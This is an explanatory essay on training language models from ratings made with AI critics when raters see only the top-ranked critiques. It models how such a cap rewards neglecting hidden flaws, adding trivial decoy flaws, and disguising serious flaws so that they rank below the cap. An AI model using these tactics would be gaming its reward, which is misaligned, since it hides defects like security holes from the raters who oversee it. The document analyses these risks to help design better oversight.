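# Training on ratings when raters see only the top-ranked AI critiques

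## How AI critiques enter the ratings that train a model

Developers train many language models by having people rate their answers, then making the kinds of answer that rate well more likely. An AI critic, a second model that lists flaws in each answer, can help the raters, who may see only the top few entries on its list. The argument against this cap is that it teaches the model to avoid conspicuous flaws but doesn't penalize subtle ones, which rank too low for raters to see.

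The evidence on this argument is indirect. No published experiment appears to have trained the same model under different caps on how many critiques raters see and then counted the flaws that raters never saw. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described a similar experiment in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, with a separate round of critic-assisted ratings and training for each setting of the critic, but judged it prohibitively expensive.

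### From ratings to a trained policy

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its standard form in statistical terms. The process starts with a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people. Training will change this model, which is called the policy. Developers sample two or more of its answers to the same prompt, and raters choose the one they prefer or score each answer, for instance from 1 to 7.

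Ratings are slow and expensive, so developers usually fit a reward model to them: a further model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how raters would judge it. For comparisons the common assumption, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, is the Bradley–Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's numbers for two answers, then

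P(raters prefer answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that raters prefer either one is 50%. If one answer leads by one point, the predicted probability that raters prefer it is about 73%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match raters' choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to make answers with a high reward more probable. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

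In all of these versions, a flaw lowers the policy's reward only if it influenced some rater's judgement or tends to occur alongside something that did.

Developers can collect all the ratings beforehand or keep collecting them as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) preferred fresh ratings in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because a reward model becomes unreliable once the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward model's training data.

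### What the critic is for

Raters miss some kinds of errors every time. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) justified building critics on the grounds that a model may learn to produce answers that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically fail to notice. A bug that each rater overlooks half the time still lowers the average rating, but one that every rater always overlooks does not, so training on those ratings does not discourage it.

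Mistakes become harder for raters to catch as models improve. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI's explanation that as ChatGPT grows more accurate "its mistakes become more subtle". The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than OpenAI's critic did, although they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. The same team ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two groups of answers differ somewhat because the critic selected the first, but the gap is large.

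After the policy produces an answer, the critic writes critiques of it, and the rater reads both before scoring. Each critique claims a flaw and explains it, and the claim may be true or false. The later steps don't have to change, but the incentive does. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes ordinary RLHF as rewarding outputs in which people find no flaws, and RLHF with a critic as rewarding outputs in which people find no flaws "with assistance from a critique model". The reward therefore depends on what the critic shows the rater.

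Developers have mostly not made public how far they use AI critiques in production ratings. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company had begun work to bring such critics into its own rating process. Neither of the two OpenAI research papers trained a policy on the assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but they cautioned that a critic can remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that new biases may make training worse if they are consistent. Limiting the length of the critic's list might introduce such a bias.

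Some later research on critics removes the human rater. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics by reinforcement learning, first on whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Other groups build reward models that write critiques before giving a verdict. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains these on human critiques and reports better results both on reward-model benchmarks and in the policies optimized against them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares several ways of checking machine critiques against human ones. In one of them, a language model first picks out the core points and filters out minor issues, a selection step much like a cap but inside an automated judge. The paper tries this on only 49 examples.

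### The ranked list and its cap

A critic can produce more critiques than a rater will read, so someone has to order them by a ranking score and set a cap, k, on how many to show. The critiques within the cap are the displayed critiques, and the rest are the tail.

Saunders and colleagues had their model write eight critiques of each summary, at eight sampling temperatures. They removed duplicates, sorted the rest by a "helpfulness score" and showed raters the full list with the scores. The score was the model's own estimate of the probability that a person would call the critique valid and helpful. It did not measure severity, the harm a flaw does. In a side analysis, the same team showed the human judge only the highest-scoring critique out of eight. McAleese and colleagues used a looser filter for their critic, CriticGPT. A search generated 28 candidate reviews of each answer, each with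 several comments, and kept one review using a formula that added a length bonus to a predicted rating. In the usual setting, that review had about four comments.

The first of two reasons to limit how many critiques raters see is to save their time. The saving was small in the 2022 work, where raters took 5.8 minutes per task with four critiques and 6.3 minutes with eight, a difference barely larger than the error bars. But those critiques were single sentences about short summaries. Checking a claim about an unfamiliar code library can take far longer, and a rater may have to check every claim on the list.

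The other reason to cap the number of critiques shown is to limit false and trivial claims. McAleese and colleagues found that lists long enough to catch more real bugs also include more invented ones, and a rater who believes an invented bug will mark down a sound answer. Under a cap, a filler critique, meaning a false or trivial one that takes up a displayed place, also pushes a real flaw into the tail, where raters don't see it. Setting a cap is reasonable, but its effect after a policy trains against it for a long time is an open question.

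### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar later version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. With a capped critic, the goal is an answer with few and mild flaws, and the proxy is the rating someone gives after reading the displayed critiques. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which apply to the cap to different degrees.

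Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone: the tallest candidates will be good on average, though less good than their height suggests. Likewise, the best-rated of many sampled answers will include some whose worst flaws happened to land in the tail. This effect is always present and, taken alone, fairly mild. Gao and colleagues worked out the case in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each point gained on the proxy then brings a gain in true quality of

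Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

so that with equal variances half of every gain is real. Quality rises more slowly than the rating, but it does rise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how much depends on the shape of the noise. If very large errors are common enough, more so than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal move in opposite directions among the top scorers. This suggests that rare, disastrous flaws in the tail should worry a developer more than many small ones.

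Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves the system out of the region where the proxy and the goal were correlated. If the three displayed critiques of an untrained policy's answer are all trivial, the answer probably has few other problems. After long training on ratings made from that display, the lower-ranked critiques may describe almost any flaw even when the top three are trivial. Gao and colleagues connect this variant with proxies that leave out relevant features, and a cap on displayed critiques necessarily does so.

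In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative. For example, a policy with a weak grasp of a subject may make both obvious and subtle errors, so obvious errors are a sign of subtle ones. If the policy learns to fix the obvious errors without understanding the subject better, their absence no longer indicates that there are few subtle errors, and the subtle errors remain.

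Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent and covers two different situations. In one, the agent has its own aims and games a measure it knows about. In the other, the regulator's own incentive creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly legendary story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras. The argument about caps requires only the cobra effect. The reward supplies the incentive, and the policy can vary something the reward doesn't measure without representing the critic or its list. A policy that did model the critic could place its own flaws below the cap on purpose, but that is a separate and stronger claim. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but they were writing about GPT‑3-series models in 2022 and expected this limitation to go away.

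Their experiments measured what happens when a reward model departs from the labels it learned from. A fixed model stood in for the human, so the labels were correct by definition. The researchers noted that this set-up could not capture a second source of over-optimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. That mismatch matters most here, because a cap on the critiques raters see affects it. More ratings under the same cap make the reward model better at predicting capped ratings without reducing the mismatch.

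### Three ways a flaw escapes

McAleese and colleagues show a Python function meant to open files only inside one safe directory. It checks whether the path begins with the directory's name, so an attacker can get around it with another directory whose name begins the same way. Suppose a policy writes this function and nobody marks it down.

A rater may score a flawed function highly because the critic never listed the problem. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognizing poor summaries than at writing critiques that explained what was wrong with them, and that larger models did not close this gap. The critic may also have listed the problem sixth when the rater saw only the top three critiques, or the rater may have read the critique and dismissed it as a quibble.

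A flaw that the critic missed calls for a better critic, and a flaw that the rater discounted calls for better instructions or a more expert rater. A flaw that the cap hid is already in the critic's output, where the developer can look it up. Showing raters the whole list for a sample of answers would separate the cases fairly well. If the rating falls, the cap was the cause, and if the rating doesn't change even though the flaw is on the list, the rater discounted it. The argument about caps concerns only flaws that the critic found and the cap hid.

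### The argument in five premises

For the cap to do serious harm, all of the following have to hold, at least roughly.

1. Only displayed critiques affect the rating. This fails if the developer feeds the tail into the reward by another route, for example by letting a model score the full list.
2. Rank does not follow severity. If the ranking put the most harmful flaws first without fail, the tail would hold only the least harmful ones, and hiding them would cost little.
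3. Raters do not make up for what is hidden. A rater who reads the answer closely may find the sixth flaw unaided, or may lower the score on a general suspicion.
4. Optimization is strong enough to exploit the gap. A blind spot in the ratings does little damage if training is too short, or too tightly tied to the starting policy, to move into it.
5. Hidden flaws do not surface by themselves as training goes on. When the policy stops making a displayed error, the next critique moves up into the vacant place. This promotion could carry a cap of three down the whole list in time, unless filler critiques occupy the places, the developer stops collecting fresh ratings, or training ends first.

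## What a capped list rewards: a worked model

A small formal model shows when a cap weakens the incentive to fix flaws and when it reverses it. The model's numbers are hypothetical. It assumes a critic that finds every flaw and makes no false claims, so any harm in the model comes from the cap alone.

Suppose an answer has n flaws. Flaw i has a ranking score sᵢ and a severity wᵢ, measured in the points that a fully informed rater would take off for it. Number the flaws from the highest ranking score to the lowest. The rater sees critiques of the first k flaws and deducts their severities:

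deduction = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ

The true loss counts every flaw:

true loss = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

If the list has k flaws or fewer, the rater sees all of them and the two sums are equal. The training reward rises as the deduction falls.

If the policy fixes a single flaw, j, and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, its gain is the drop in the deduction.

- If flaw j is in the tail, the rater never saw it and the display stays the same. The gain is 0.
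- If flaw j is on display and the list is longer than k, the rater stops deducting wⱼ, but flaw k+1 moves up and the rater deducts for that instead. The gain is wⱼ − wₖ₊₁.
- If the whole list fits within the cap, nothing is waiting to move up. The gain is wⱼ, the full severity.

So when the list is longer than the cap, the policy raises its rating only by fixing a displayed flaw that is worse than the one that takes its place. If the replacement is worse, the rating drops even though the answer has improved.

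Ranking scores affect the rating here only through the order they produce. If that order were unrelated to severity, the next flaw in line would be as likely to be worse than a given displayed flaw as to be milder. Ignoring ties, half of all single repairs to displayed flaws would then lower the rating, and the average gain would be zero. Beyond the cap, the number of flaws would also have no effect on the average rating. With k = 3, an answer with forty flaws would lose as many points on average as one with four, provided their flaws were equally severe on average.

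### Five flaws and three places

Take a Python function with five flaws and a cap of three. In rank order, they are:

- A, an unclear variable name (severity 1)
- B, a crash on empty input (4)
- C, a comment that misdescribes the code (2)
- D, a path check that an attacker can get around (5)
- E, a file that the function never closes (3)

The rater sees A, B and C and deducts 7 points. The true loss is 15.

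| Flaw fixed | Critiques then on display | Deduction | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 7 | 15 |
| A | B, C, D | 11 | 14 |
| B | A, C, D | 8 | 11 |
| C | A, B, D | 10 | 13 |
| D | A, B, C | 7 | 10 |
| E | A, B, C | 7 | 12 |

Each repair in the table improves the function, but no single repair improves its rating. The policy loses four points for renaming the variable, because the critique of the path check moves into the freed place on the list. It gains nothing for fixing the path check, which is the worst flaw. Of the ten possible pairs of repairs, only B and D together bring the deduction below 7, to 6.

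Fixing A, B and C, the flaws the rater saw, doesn't help either. The remaining flaws, D and E, both fit within the cap, so the rater deducts 8, and the function gets a worse rating than the original, which has all five flaws. The rating clearly improves only when the policy also fixes D, which lowers the deduction to 3. A one-step model can't show whether repeated rounds of training would get a policy past the lower rating.

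### When rank follows severity

Ranked from worst to mildest, the same five severities are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the rater deducts 12 for the three displayed flaws. Fixing one of them gains 3, 2 or 1 points, where a rater with the full list would have granted 5, 4 or 3. Each gain is 2 points smaller because the flaw of severity 2 moves up into the displayed list. No gain can be negative, since the flaw that moves up is never worse than the one it replaces.

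That guarantee covers repairs to a given answer, but not comparisons between different answers. An answer with flaws of 5, 4 and 4 has a true loss of 13, and the rater deducts all of it. The answer with five flaws has a true loss of 15, but the rater deducts only 12, so it gets the higher rating. Even with a perfect ranking, the cap favours answers that spread their harm over many flaws.

Machine translation has a real scoring rule of this kind. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark the errors in a text, and a formula adds up fixed weights for them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets the weights at 5 for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, and has raters mark no more than the five most severe errors in each segment of text. A segment with seven major errors therefore scores 25, and it still scores 25 after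 one or two of them are repaired. The limit was meant to keep long segments from weighing too heavily, and the scores were used to rank translation systems, not to train a policy. The annotation guidelines in *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025), which covers Bhili, Hindi and English, also allow five errors per segment and ask for the most consequential.

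The more thoroughly someone looks for errors, the more often a limit of five will cut some off. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists checked English–Russian translations without time pressure and marked an average of 4.66 errors per segment. Annotators in the official evaluation campaign had marked 0.65. A limit of five would hardly ever have shortened the campaign's lists, but it would probably have shortened many of the linguists'. Likewise, as an AI critic gets better at finding flaws, a fixed cap hides more of them.

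### What pays besides fixing flaws

The simplest thing a policy can do under a cap is neglect the flaws that rank too low to be shown. Effort spent on them earns no reward, so training does nothing to preserve it. If that effort lowers reward, for instance by making answers longer in a way that raters dislike, training will tend to remove it.

The policy can also gain by keeping, or even adding, a minor but conspicuous flaw, because it takes a place that a serious flaw would otherwise fill. Suppose the answer already has at least k flaws, and the policy adds one of severity c that ranks in the top k. The flaw in place k drops out of view, and the deduction changes by c − wₖ. In the Python function, a misspelt word of severity 1 at the top of the list pushes out C. The deduction falls from 7 to 6, while the true loss rises to 16. Three such misspellings would reduce the deduction to 3, however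 dangerous the function's other flaws were.

This displacement can arise without any planning by the policy. If answers with small, obvious slips get better ratings than otherwise equally flawed answers, training makes the slips more common. But adding a slip to an answer with fewer than k flaws only lowers its rating, so displacement helps only when the answer already has at least k flaws and the slip pushes a worse one off the list. It never helps if critiques are ranked by severity, because a trivial flaw then ranks below the worse ones.

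A filler critique has the same effect without any change to the answer, even when the rater recognizes it as false and deducts nothing. Filler ranked below the cap is harmless and even useful, because when the next critique in the ranking is filler, fixing a displayed flaw raises the rating by that flaw's full severity.

Repeated critiques can also fill a display. In one randomly chosen example that Saunders and colleagues published, the critic's five surviving critiques of a summary were all about one word, "principals", which should have been "principles". The three valid ones had the highest helpfulness scores, between 0.58 and 0.73, and two of them differed only by a full stop, so removing exact duplicates had left both in. A cap of three would have shown the rater one spelling mistake three times. The rater would have missed nothing serious in that case, since the critic raised no other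 problem. Human annotators also repeat themselves. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an annotator who marked a wrong German verb twice because the mistake also affected the auxiliary.

Finally, a policy can gain by making a flaw rank lower without fixing it. Once a displayed flaw falls below place k, the rater sees the same list as if the flaw had been fixed. The gain is again wⱼ − wₖ₊₁, but the true loss doesn't change. In the list ranked 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, pushing the worst flaw below the cap lowers the deduction from 12 to 9, just as fixing it would. Ranking by severity preserves the incentive to fix flaws only if the policy can't influence the ranking scores. When the whole list fits within the cap, lowering a flaw's rank gains nothing, and fixing it still earns full credit.

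Nobody appears to have measured how easily a policy could learn to lower a flaw's rank, but people can make flaws harder for a critic to catch. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code, let them query the critic, and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The bugs became noticeably subtler, both for the critic and for the researchers. Missing a bug is different from ranking it low, but a flaw that is hard to see or explain can lead to either.

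### A threshold instead of a cap

A developer could instead show every critique whose ranking score passes a fixed threshold. The display then has no set number of places, so a repair doesn't promote anything. The gains for each kind of change, with a positive number meaning a better rating, are:

| Change to the answer | Cap, list longer than k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a displayed flaw j | wⱼ − wₖ₊₁ | wⱼ |
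| Fix a hidden flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Add a conspicuous flaw of severity c | wₖ − c | −c |
| Push a displayed flaw j out of view without fixing it | wⱼ − wₖ₊₁ | wⱼ |

A threshold removes the reversal and the reward for displacement. If the five flaws have ranking scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.65, the rater again sees A, B and C and deducts 7. Fixing A, B or C now lowers the deduction to 6, 3 or 5, respectively.

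But a flaw below the threshold is never shown, however few other flaws there are. A function with only D and E gets a perfect rating despite a true loss of 8, and the rater never learns of the path check, whereas the cap would show it as soon as a place was free. Pushing a displayed flaw out of view also raises the rating more under a threshold, because no other flaw takes its place. Which scheme does less harm therefore depends on whether the policy can more easily leave decoys or disguise its flaws.

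Thresholds also have practical drawbacks. They don't limit the length of the list, as the cap was meant to, and they need ranking scores that mean the same thing from one answer to the next. Saunders and colleagues noted this second requirement when they considered judging answers by the critic's helpfulness score alone.

CriticGPT's rule falls between the two schemes. It added a fixed bonus to a review's predicted rating for each passage the review commented on. At four settings of the bonus, reviews averaged two, three, four and five comments, but the number of comments on any one answer was not fixed. If the predicted rating were a sum over comments, the rule would act as a threshold, keeping each comment whose contribution plus the bonus exceeded zero. But the reward model rates each review as a whole, so fixing one flaw can still change which others the review mentions.

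A rubric is a checklist of criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. Scoring by rubric works much like a threshold, because the list stays the same whatever the policy fixes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy trained this way with the model it started from, using AI judges and seven-point scales. The trained policy gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. The paper attributes the pattern to criteria that reward what an answer includes and leave out other qualities. This supports the worked model's prediction of neglect but can't support its prediction of reversal, which needs a promoted flaw.

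### Do raters add up severities?

Automated judges often do add up scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a weighted sum over criteria that the judge checks one by one, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls summing or averaging the default, although nonlinear formulas are common too. It also shows that criteria of equal weight can yield unequal gains, even when the judge correctly tells met from unmet criteria. The worked model should therefore use the judge's actual deductions in place of severity. A repair then lowers the score when the judge deducts more for the promoted flaw than for the fixed one, whatever their real harm.

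Translation evaluation offers the best test with human raters, who often list errors and also give a separate overall score. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark each error in English–German translations as minor or major, then score the segment from 0 to 100. The weights that best reproduced the overall scores were 1 for a minor error and 4.8 for a major one, very close to the 1 and 5 used in MQM. Raters therefore seem to weigh errors roughly as the model assumes, but the fit is loose. The number of major errors had a correlation of −0.52 with the score, and the number of minor errors only −0.20.

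A rating on a bounded scale can't drop by the same amount for every additional error, because it would eventually reach the bottom of the scale. As long as the rating always falls when the summed severity rises, this changes the size of each gain but not its sign, so the repairs that lower the rating in the Python example would still lower it.

The reversal also occurs when the rater considers only the worst displayed flaw. Saunders and colleagues tried this rule in one variant, with eight critiques displayed. In the example, the rater would deduct 4 for the crash. Repairing any of the three displayed flaws would bring the path check into view and raise the deduction to 5.

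The assumption that flaws add up is more doubtful for the true loss. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes the weighted sum for treating criteria as an unordered checklist, and the same objection applies to flaws, which can depend on each other. A misleading comment, for example, hardly matters in code that nobody should run. A sum also lets minor strengths make up for a serious flaw. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that an answer missing a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. If one security hole makes a function unusable, the version with all five flaws and the version with only D and E are equally bad, and ranking the first above the second is no longer much of an error. But fixing the path check would still earn no reward, which is the more serious failure.

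### Two answers side by side

The simplest way to add comparative ratings to the model is to have the rater compare the two deductions, with some noise. Suppose each point of severity is worth a quarter of a point of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would then prefer the function with the renamed variable over the original 27% of the time, and the function with only D and E over the original 44% of the time. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques side by side because human ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks. Side-by-side rating reduces noise but doesn't remove the bias caused by the cap.

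An attentive rater could correct part of it, though. If the two functions differ only in the variable name, the list for the renamed version contains the path check, and the rater can see the same line in the original. A rater who counts it against both deducts 12 from the original and 11 from the renamed version, so the repair earns its true value of 1. This works for any single repair to a displayed flaw, provided the rater recognizes that both answers have the promoted flaw. It doesn't help with flaws in the tail, because if the policy fixes D, neither list mentions D. And two answers that a policy samples independently often have different flaws, so there may be few that the rater can count against both.

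There is little evidence on how critiques affect comparisons. Saunders and colleagues initially tried using critiques to help with comparisons, taking the judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made a single rater measurably more accurate. Model-written critiques brought small gains within the noise, and the team moved on to a different task. If critiques hardly affect comparisons, capping them can't do much damage, but the models that wrote critiques in 2022 were far weaker than current ones.

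### Raters who form one overall impression

A rater may instead read the critiques, look over the answer and choose a score without any arithmetic, but the displayed critiques still influence that score. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw the model's critiques gave its answers an average of 4.9 out of 7, and people who saw none gave 5.6. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT‑4 marked errors before annotators edited the marks and chose an overall score. The final lists had 1.63 errors per segment and the average score was 76.7 out of 100, compared with 0.45 errors and 81.8 when annotators worked alone. Different annotators worked under the two conditions, so differences between them may explain some of the gap.

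Other results suggest that the list of errors accounts for only part of a rater's overall impression. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, the second group of annotators marked more than twice as many errors as the first (1.00 per segment against 0.45) but gave slightly higher scores (84.5 against 81.8). In the study by Popov and colleagues, linguists narrowly gave a human translation the highest overall score, but it ranked third, behind two machine systems, by the MQM sum of the errors they marked. They had rated it highest for fluency, which the error sum reflected less strongly.

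The model can accommodate such a rater with one more number. Let λ be the share of the tail's severity that enters the rating anyway, because the rater notices the flaws unaided or has a sense that something is wrong. The deduction becomes

w₁ + … + wₖ + λ(wₖ₊₁ + … + wₙ)

and, when the list is longer than k, fixing a displayed flaw gains

wⱼ − (1 − λ)wₖ₊₁

while fixing a hidden flaw gains λwⱼ. With λ = 0 this is the original model, and with λ = 1 the cap has no effect.

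Some of the example's results break down at a lower λ than others. The function with only D and E scores below the original only while λ is below one eighth, so a rater with even a modest sense of the hidden flaws ranks the two correctly. Fixing the crash raises the score again once λ passes 0.2. Fixing the comment raises it only when λ is above 0.6, and renaming the variable only when λ is above 0.8, because both flaws are so much milder than the path check. At λ = 0.5, a policy gains 1.5 points by fixing the crash and 2.5 by fixing the path check, but still loses 1.5 by renaming the variable.

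## Whether a critique's rank reflects how serious the flaw is

In the worked model, sorting critiques by severity is enough to keep any single repair from lowering a rating. Developers can't sort real critiques that way, because nobody knows exactly how much harm each flaw would do. They have to sort by a score that a model can produce, and premise 2 depends on how closely that score tracks severity.

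### What the ranking scores measure

The helpfulness score that Saunders and colleagues used to sort critiques is a prediction of a labeler's yes-or-no verdict:

Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no))

A critique of a spelling mistake and a critique of an invented fact can both deserve a "yes". Suppose a critic gives 0.95 to the critique of the unclear variable name (severity 1) and 0.60 to the critique of the path check (severity 5). The critique of the variable name ranks first. Multiplying each score by the flaw's severity gives 0.95 and 3.0, which reverses the order, but the developer would need a separate estimate of severity because the score doesn't include one.

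The score does partly reflect a critique's value. The same team had the model revise its own summaries using the critique with the highest helpfulness score. The revisions tended to improve as the team sampled more critiques to choose from, though the results were noisy.

A reward model fitted to raters' preferences is more likely to reflect severity. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare four critiques of the same code and rate each one overall from 1 to 7. The instructions favoured accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. Contractors also judged separately whether each critique had missed any clear and severe problem. Severity thus influenced the overall rating, but so did style and brevity, and each rating applied to a whole critique containing several comments.

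Contractors agreed most on whether a critique had caught a particular bug that someone had already described to them. When they compared critiques of low-rated answers from ordinary ChatGPT data, they often disagreed about which was better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two critiques that split raters evenly get equal scores. A reward model can learn large score differences only where raters agree, so it will probably separate critiques of concrete, well-described bugs more sharply than critiques of obscure bugs.

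The developer could instead have the critic rate its confidence in each flaw or the flaw's severity. Confidence, like the helpfulness score, can be high for a trivial flaw. Severity is the right quantity, but the critic can exaggerate it. In one published sample, CriticGPT found the hole in the safe-directory function's path check, but it also warned that opening the file only for reading could create vulnerabilities and that printing the error message could expose the program's internal workings. McAleese and colleagues noted that it had overstated the severity of these other issues. Severity labels can't do much to rank flaws if the critic describes most of them as security risks.

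### Flaws that are easy to locate and check

All of these scores tend to rise when the critic can point to a flaw and a reader can confirm it quickly. A labeler who can't verify a claim about an unfamiliar library has little reason to call it helpful, even if it is true. McAleese and colleagues said they trained on bugs they had inserted, and so already knew about, partly because obscure claims are hard to check.

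CriticGPT's format also favors flaws with a definite location, because it attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the answer. A wrong comparison in a single line is easier to flag this way than two functions that make incompatible assumptions. The team acknowledged that real bugs can spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and that they hadn't studied such cases. A different format can avoid this bias. The critics that Saunders and colleagues trained wrote free-standing sentences, and most of their critiques were about omissions from a summary, which have no passage to quote.

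Rare kinds of flaw may also rank low. CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the bugs inserted in its training data. A flaw's score can therefore depend on how often the critic's trainers included similar flaws, regardless of its severity.

It is less clear that severe flaws are generally harder to find. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that contractors had inserted with bugs that raters had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The caught bugs were easier to find and less severe. This looks like the pattern behind premise 2, but it could result from how the team collected the bugs. Raters had already found all the caught bugs, while contractors had designed the inserted ones to get past a critic.

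Many severe flaws are also easy to notice. A function that crashes on empty input produces an error message, but a slightly misleading comment doesn't. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of code review over several rounds, found that language models detected major, blocking and critical defects more often than minor and trivial ones. It attributes this to severe defects affecting a program's behaviour more and leaving clearer traces in code changes, reviewers' discussions and later revisions. A policy's new answer has no discussion or later revisions, so the difference in detection may be smaller when a critic reviews it for a rater.

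The advantage also varies between models. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another test of code review, an agent using GPT-5.2 caught 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium ones, and one using GPT-5-mini caught 48.8% and 26.0%. Agents using the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B showed no clear difference. Both benchmarks measured whether the model found a defect, not how it ranked the defect. A critic that finds severe flaws more often probably ranks them higher, but even the GPT-5 agents missed more than half of the high-severity defects.

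### Knowing that an answer is flawed without saying why

To measure the gap between recognizing a poor answer and explaining what is wrong with it, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: generation (writing an answer), discrimination (judging whether an answer contains a flaw), and critique (stating the flaw in words).

To put the three on one scale, the team turned discrimination and critique into ways of choosing between two answers:

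- For generation, they measured the average quality of a single answer.
- For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and they kept the one it judged less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model wrote a critique of each answer. People judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were, and the team kept the answer that came off better.

The better the kept answer, the stronger the ability. Leaving ties aside, a perfect choice would beat the single answer 75% of the time. Half the time the kept answer is the single answer itself, which counts as half a win, and the other half it wins outright. If discrimination leads to better choices than critique does, the model has relevant knowledge that it doesn't put into its critiques.

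Besides summarization, the team used four artificial tasks in which a program could check every answer and critique. In the task of adding six-digit numbers, a critique names a wrong digit. In 3-SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a critique names a part of the formula that fails. The other two tasks were alphabetizing words and answering reading-comprehension questions.

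Discrimination beat critique on summaries and 3-SAT but lost to it on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. It may have narrowed with scale on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend was the opposite on reading comprehension. The finding that the gap didn't close with scale is therefore best supported for summaries, the only realistic task in the set.

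The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. A discriminator might guess that a summary is poor from its author's writing style, without knowing of any flaw. The critic could try out claims it had little confidence in, because people discarded invalid critiques before the team chose an answer. Discrimination still did better on summaries.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, their critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The team tentatively concluded that a discriminator does not adequately measure what a model knows. No one seems to have published a comparable measurement for current models.

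If a model can't describe a flaw at all, it writes no critique of it, so the cap on how many critiques labelers see doesn't matter. If it can describe the flaw only vaguely, the critique would tend to rank low, because labelers are unlikely to find it helpful. Neither team tested how often the second case occurs.

### The search behind CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues chose how much a critic should report with a procedure they called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relied on the rule that each comment starts with a quotation from the answer. The procedure had four steps:

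1. Insert the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the results with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending from each of these, insert another opening marker and sample four more continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two again and continue, for four rounds in all.

The first round yields four critiques and each of the other three yields eight, and the search picks one of these 28 by its reward-model score plus the length bonus. Because the model might otherwise stop after one or two comments, the forced quotation lets the search compare short and long critiques of the same answer. The team matched the four settings of the bonus to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of length among the sampled critiques.

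Plotting the four settings gives a trade-off curve between how often contractors judged a critique comprehensive, meaning that it omitted no clear and severe problem, and how often it contained an invented problem or a nitpick. Longer critiques were more often comprehensive but also more often contained these spurious claims. ChatGPT with the same search and reward model averaged four to seven comments, against two to five for CriticGPT, and became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than the curve, because their critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's alone and included fewer spurious claims.

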